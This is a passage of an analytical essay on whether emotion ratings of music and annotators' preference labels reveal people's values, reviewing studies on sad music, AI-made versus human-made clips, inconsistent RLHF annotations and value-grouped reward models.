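If any of premises 1 to 3 fails, a reward model trained on emotion labels isn't learning values. Premise 4 doesn't depend on the others, because music could be a good place to study disagreement even if emotion labels revealed nothing about anyone's values.

### What listeners report

Attentive listeners may still answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. To measure perceived valence for *AImoclips* (2025), a benchmark of AI-generated music, researchers had 111 people rate in Korean how much "pleasure" each clip conveyed, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. But someone who finds a cheerful clip irritating might call it unpleasant, and her rating would record dislike. The survey showed pictures beside the scale to clarify it, which probably prevented some of these misreadings.

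A single rating also can't show mixed feelings. The University of Jyväskylä's *How people use music shapes emotional experiences, new study finds* (2026) describes a survey in which 2,137 people from 84 countries each named a song that mattered to them and rated the emotions they felt while listening. People tended to feel more mixed emotions with songs they used to express their identity and fewer with songs they used for distraction. On a valence scale from 1 to 9, a listener who feels joy and grief together and a listener who feels nothing may both answer 5.

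Ladinig and Schellenberg (2012), in *Liking Unfamiliar Music*, avoided this problem by asking 61 students how strong their emotion was for each excerpt and, separately, where it fell between purely sad and purely happy. Feelings were most mixed when the music had conflicting cues, such as a fast tempo in a minor key.

What a listener feels also depends on why she is listening. *Episode model* (Eerola, Kirts and Saarikallio, 2024) proposes that emotional experiences with music fall into five types according to their purpose, such as relaxing, feeling close to others or working through one's own emotions. This is a theory, but some evidence suggests that the sound alone explains only part of what people feel. In *Emotions, Mechanisms, and Individual Differences in Music Listening* (Juslin, Sakka and colleagues, 2022), 44 people reported their emotions and answered questions such as whether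 the music had brought back memories. These answers predicted their emotions better than 14 acoustic features did, although the connection may be exaggerated because the same people gave both sets of answers straight after each piece.

Anna may therefore have given the song a 3 because she once heard it at a funeral. Her rating still describes how the song struck her, so premise 1 mostly holds for careful listeners who understand the question. But it holds only for one occasion and one purpose, and few datasets record either. Emotion labels that researchers assign to music are less reliable. In *Exploring neural correlates of emotional and social listening*, people who listened alone to music chosen as sad rated their calmness at 2.34 out of 4 and their sadness at only 1.68.

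### Sad songs that people love

People generally prefer music that makes them feel good. *Wearable Music2Emotion* (2025), which tested AI-generated music, found a correlation of 0.60 between valence and liking, but almost none (0.02) between arousal and liking. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.60 means that a reward for positive valence would choose the less-liked of two clips about 29% of the time. Many of those mistakes would probably involve sad music that people love.

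*Liking music with and without sadness* (Schubert, 2024) cites estimates that a quarter to a half of people love some music that gives them negative feelings. Schubert asked 50 people, mostly music students, to pick a piece they loved that made them sad. On average, they rated their liking at 90 out of 100. He then asked how their liking would change if the sadness, and nothing else, could be removed. The average answer was −0.83 on a scale from −2 (they would like the piece a lot less) to 2 (a lot more). When he asked directly, 83% said that sadness added to their enjoyment.

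It is hard to imagine music without the emotion it causes, and people may guess wrongly about how they would react. A comparison group chose music that moved them and imagined no longer being moved by it. Their average answer was −0.77, so people may expect to like a favourite piece less whatever they imagine removing from it. The study gives stronger evidence that people can love music that saddens them than it does that the sadness causes their pleasure.

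Vuoskoski and Eerola (2017) explain the pleasure differently in *The Pleasure Evoked by Sad Music*. They played five sad excerpts to 308 people and found that those who felt sadder tended to like the music slightly more, with a correlation of 0.22. Feelings of being moved statistically accounted for the whole correlation. Schubert replies that "moved" and "sad" overlap in meaning, so people who feel one will tend to report the other. A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a system rewarded for positive valence would reject the music either way.

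The relationship can also reverse depending on which music researchers play. Ladinig and Schellenberg's 48 excerpts ranged from happy to sad, and students who felt sadder over the whole set liked it less (−0.39). That figure is based on each student's averages, so it doesn't show how they reacted to the saddest excerpts. Listeners who liked music that saddened them tended to score higher on openness to experience or lower on extraversion. Giving every listener the same penalty for sadness would therefore serve some kinds of people worse than others.

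Tension, anger and fear may be safer to penalise than sadness. In *A comparison of dimensional and discrete models*, which used short musical sounds, preference fell less with sadness than with any of those emotions. But different people rated sadness and preference, so the study couldn't show whether some individuals preferred the sad sounds.

Suppose Anna gives the piano song 3 for valence and 9 for liking, and gives a piece of lobby music 5 for both. If the reward were the valence rating, training would push a generator towards the lobby music and away from the song she loves. The obvious remedy is to train on her liking ratings instead, and use the emotion ratings to find sad songs when she asks for them.

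Asking listeners separately about liking and emotion doesn't make their answers entirely independent. In EMMA's data, Strauss and colleagues found that liking was the strongest and most consistent predictor of how intensely people felt emotions, ahead of their current mood. People may like music because it moves them, or they may let themselves be moved only by music they like. A much larger test may be possible with data from the online game run by Yurdum and colleagues, in which players rated how much they liked each song before they rated their emotions. The researchers haven't analysed the liking ratings.

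### AI-made and human-made music

Listeners can also prefer one piece while judging that another better achieves its intended emotional effect. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) tested this with 152 people and two pairs of one-minute clips, one pair calm and the other upbeat. For each pair, the AI generator Suno and a producer at Myndstream, a wellness music company, each made one clip from the same written brief. Participants chose which clip they preferred and which conveyed the intended emotion more effectively.

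| | AI-made clip | Human-made clip |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 51% | 43% |
| More effective | 34% | 59% |

The remaining answers were "neither" or "unclear". A participant's two answers agreed about 71% of the time. Of those who preferred a human-made clip, 89% also found it more effective, compared with 55% of those who preferred an AI-made clip.

The study shows that questions about emotion and preference can produce different winners even when the same people answer both. A generator trained only to convey the requested emotion could therefore move away from the music its users would choose. Four clips are too few to show whether people make more effective music than AI does. Suno also made each of its clips in a single attempt, and Myndstream employed one of the two researchers.

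### When a choice conflicts with a value

The same experiment shows why a preference for a sound may be a poor guide to what someone cares about. When the researchers labelled the clips correctly, 41% of participants preferred the calm AI-made clip, compared with 72% when the labels were swapped so that people thought a human had made it. Participants who strongly opposed AI in music still preferred AI-made clips two-thirds of the time, probably because many of them mistook the clips for human work. A reward model trained on their choices and the audio would learn to favour the sound of the AI-made clips, but it wouldn't learn that these listeners want people to make their music.

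A listener can also find one song more pleasurable and another more meaningful. *How experiencing eudaimonic emotions through music shapes prosocial and altruistic behavior* describes an experiment in which people heard music that they had called either meaningful or pleasurable. The meaningful music left them more moved and with a stronger desire to express love. Someone might choose the pleasurable song on most evenings and still be much sorrier to lose the meaningful one, so counting her choices would give the wrong impression of which mattered more to her.

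### Answers without a settled preference

Some annotators' answers don't express a preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should check for such answers before deciding how to combine annotators' answers. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time.

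They sort annotators' answers into four types, each with its own remedy:

| Type | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no view but had to answer | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task confused the person, or she misread it | Fix the task or screen annotators |
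| Genuine preference | The answer reflects a real attitude | Train on it, and preserve disagreement |

The researchers' evidence comes from two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In one of them, PRISM, some people rated the same chatbot answer more than once. For example, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

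The researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't mean that 57% of all annotators' answers are non-attitudes. They also decided each case's type largely from its content. They assumed nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, but had no direct evidence of what annotators were thinking.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. She may have held a firm view about sabotage but not understood the technical language in one version.

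The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just random noise that averages out. But part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates every prompt at least 90 can't give two ratings 15 points apart, while someone whose ratings are near 50 easily can. Removing inconsistent annotators might therefore remove people with moderate views along with people who have no view. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown whether this filtering improves a reward model.

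Their proposals for collecting data are more convincing than the filter. They suggest that developers repeat some items in a later session, reword others, vary the order of the options, and ask several questions about the same value. Repeating even a small share of the items would help. Music researchers could do the same with little extra work, and they should, because Bruder and colleagues collected repeated ratings of voices and showed that a single rating is weak evidence of settled taste.

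Consistent answers don't by themselves show what a person values. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass every repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values although they had understood the question differently. To discover this, researchers would have to ask them what they meant.

### Reasons as evidence of values

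A label shows more about a person's values when it comes with a written reason. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) try to identify the values behind labels and make a model's predictions reliable for each value. They group labels by clustering the written reasons by meaning, by matching labels to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, or by sorting them by annotators' characteristics, such as age or ethnicity.

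The model learns a list of numbers for each value group and adds it to its representation of the text. An extra penalty pushes the average prediction in each group towards that group's actual answers. For pairwise preferences, the researchers instead adapt the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(A,S) - r(B,S)}{u(S)}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the set of value groups that a judgement belongs to, and $u(S)$ is a learned number that controls how decisive those groups' preferences are. A larger $u$ moves the prediction towards 50%. Two value groups can therefore rank the same answers differently, or agree on the ranking but with different certainty.

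The table compares this method with training on majority labels and with a simpler model that has a separate output for each value group. The score for chatbot preferences is accuracy, and the score for the rest measures how well the model ranks examples. Guessing would score 0.5 on both measures.

| Task | Source of groups | Majority labels | Separate outputs | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
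| Moral duties | Written reasons | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Everyday moral situations | Schwartz's values | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Chatbot preferences | Broad value classes | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Toxic conversations | Demographics | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Safety of generated images | Demographics | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The new method's probabilities were also better calibrated within each value group. But the higher scores are weaker evidence about values than they seem. When the groups come from written reasons, the model is given the group of the reason behind the label it is predicting. A label is more likely to be "oppose" if the reason is about protecting life, so the group reveals part of the answer. A harder test would be to infer a person's values from her other labels and then predict a new one.

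The two moral tasks also aren't direct evidence of what people value, because GPT-4 generated the labels and reasons in their dataset, ValuePrism. The demographic groups come from human annotators, but Parappan and Henao describe them only as stand-ins for values. The chatbot preference task is the closest to ordinary reward modelling, and the gain over majority labels there was three percentage points.

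The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some answers express real values, and Parappan and Henao don't claim that each person has one fixed set of values. Their method assigns a value perspective to each judgement, so the same annotator can appear in several groups. Developers could repeat a question to see whether a judgement lasts and ask for written reasons to learn what it is about. Both would work for music too. If Anna says twice, two weeks apart, that she treasures the piano song because her grandmother played it, a developer has learned something about what she values that valence ratings wouldn't reveal.

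### From songs to moral questions

No outside measurement can settle whether a song is wistful or how much weight honesty should have against kindness, and some disagreements about both music and values probably last. Yurdum and colleagues found that felt emotion varied much more within countries than between them, and they point to earlier research with the same pattern for personality and values. If that pattern holds, a developer who inferred someone's moral views from her nationality would make a similar mistake to one who used her nationality to choose her songs.

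Personalization can end a disagreement over music, because each listener can have their own playlist, but it can't end a moral one. If Anna thinks it is wrong for a chatbot to help people deceive their families, she will still object to other people's chatbots doing so even if hers refuses.

The stakes also differ, since a wrong emotion label may give a listener three minutes of unsuitable music, while a wrong harm rating could help train a system that gives dangerous advice. Annotators may think harder about a serious question. But a listener reports an experience she has just had, whereas an annotator may be considering a moral question for the first time. Ghafouri and colleagues expect answers without a settled preference to be most common for abstract or unfamiliar questions. The share of disagreement that lasts could therefore be higher or lower for music than for moral judgements.

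Reasons can also show that a moral view needs correcting, which is mostly not true of feelings about songs. The person who gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0 would presumably change one rating if she saw that they were equivalent. But if a song saddens Anna on Monday and calms her on Tuesday, she has nothing to correct. A system that collects moral judgements should therefore let people compare cases, hear objections and revise their answers before it counts them. Doing this with felt emotion could just pressure listeners into reporting what others feel.

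Perceived emotion falls somewhere in between. A listener who learns that a cheerful tune has lyrics about a murder may reasonably change her mind about what it expresses. Yurdum and colleagues mention Aboriginal Australian songs that help people navigate and tell spiritual stories. Outsiders find the meaning of these songs hard to grasp. Someone who knows that background can better judge what such a song expresses, but not what another listener feels.

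### What survives if only some premises hold

Emotion labels are useful for mood tags and for finding a sad song on request, even if listeners are reporting only how music strikes them, not what they prefer. In that case, the labels shouldn't be used to measure quality. If a listener's emotion labels also predict what she likes, a service can use them to help choose her music. Before treating her choices as her values, the service would still need evidence of her reasons for them and evidence that they last.

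The mathematics of learning from music ratings carries over completely to moral questions. Minimising squared error gives the mean whether people are rating music or the ethics of lying, and Bradley-Terry training follows the Borda count under the same conditions in both cases. Methods such as repeating questions and keeping anonymous IDs should also carry over. Measured quantities, including how many raters a study needs and how much of the disagreement is stable, shouldn't. Personalisation carries over only to choices that mainly affect the person making them.

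Researchers could ask the same people to rate songs and judge moral cases, give a reason each time, and repeat both tasks a few weeks later. The results would show whether moral disagreements last longer than musical ones. If half the participants also read opposing arguments between sessions, the researchers could compare how much those arguments change moral judgements and emotion ratings.
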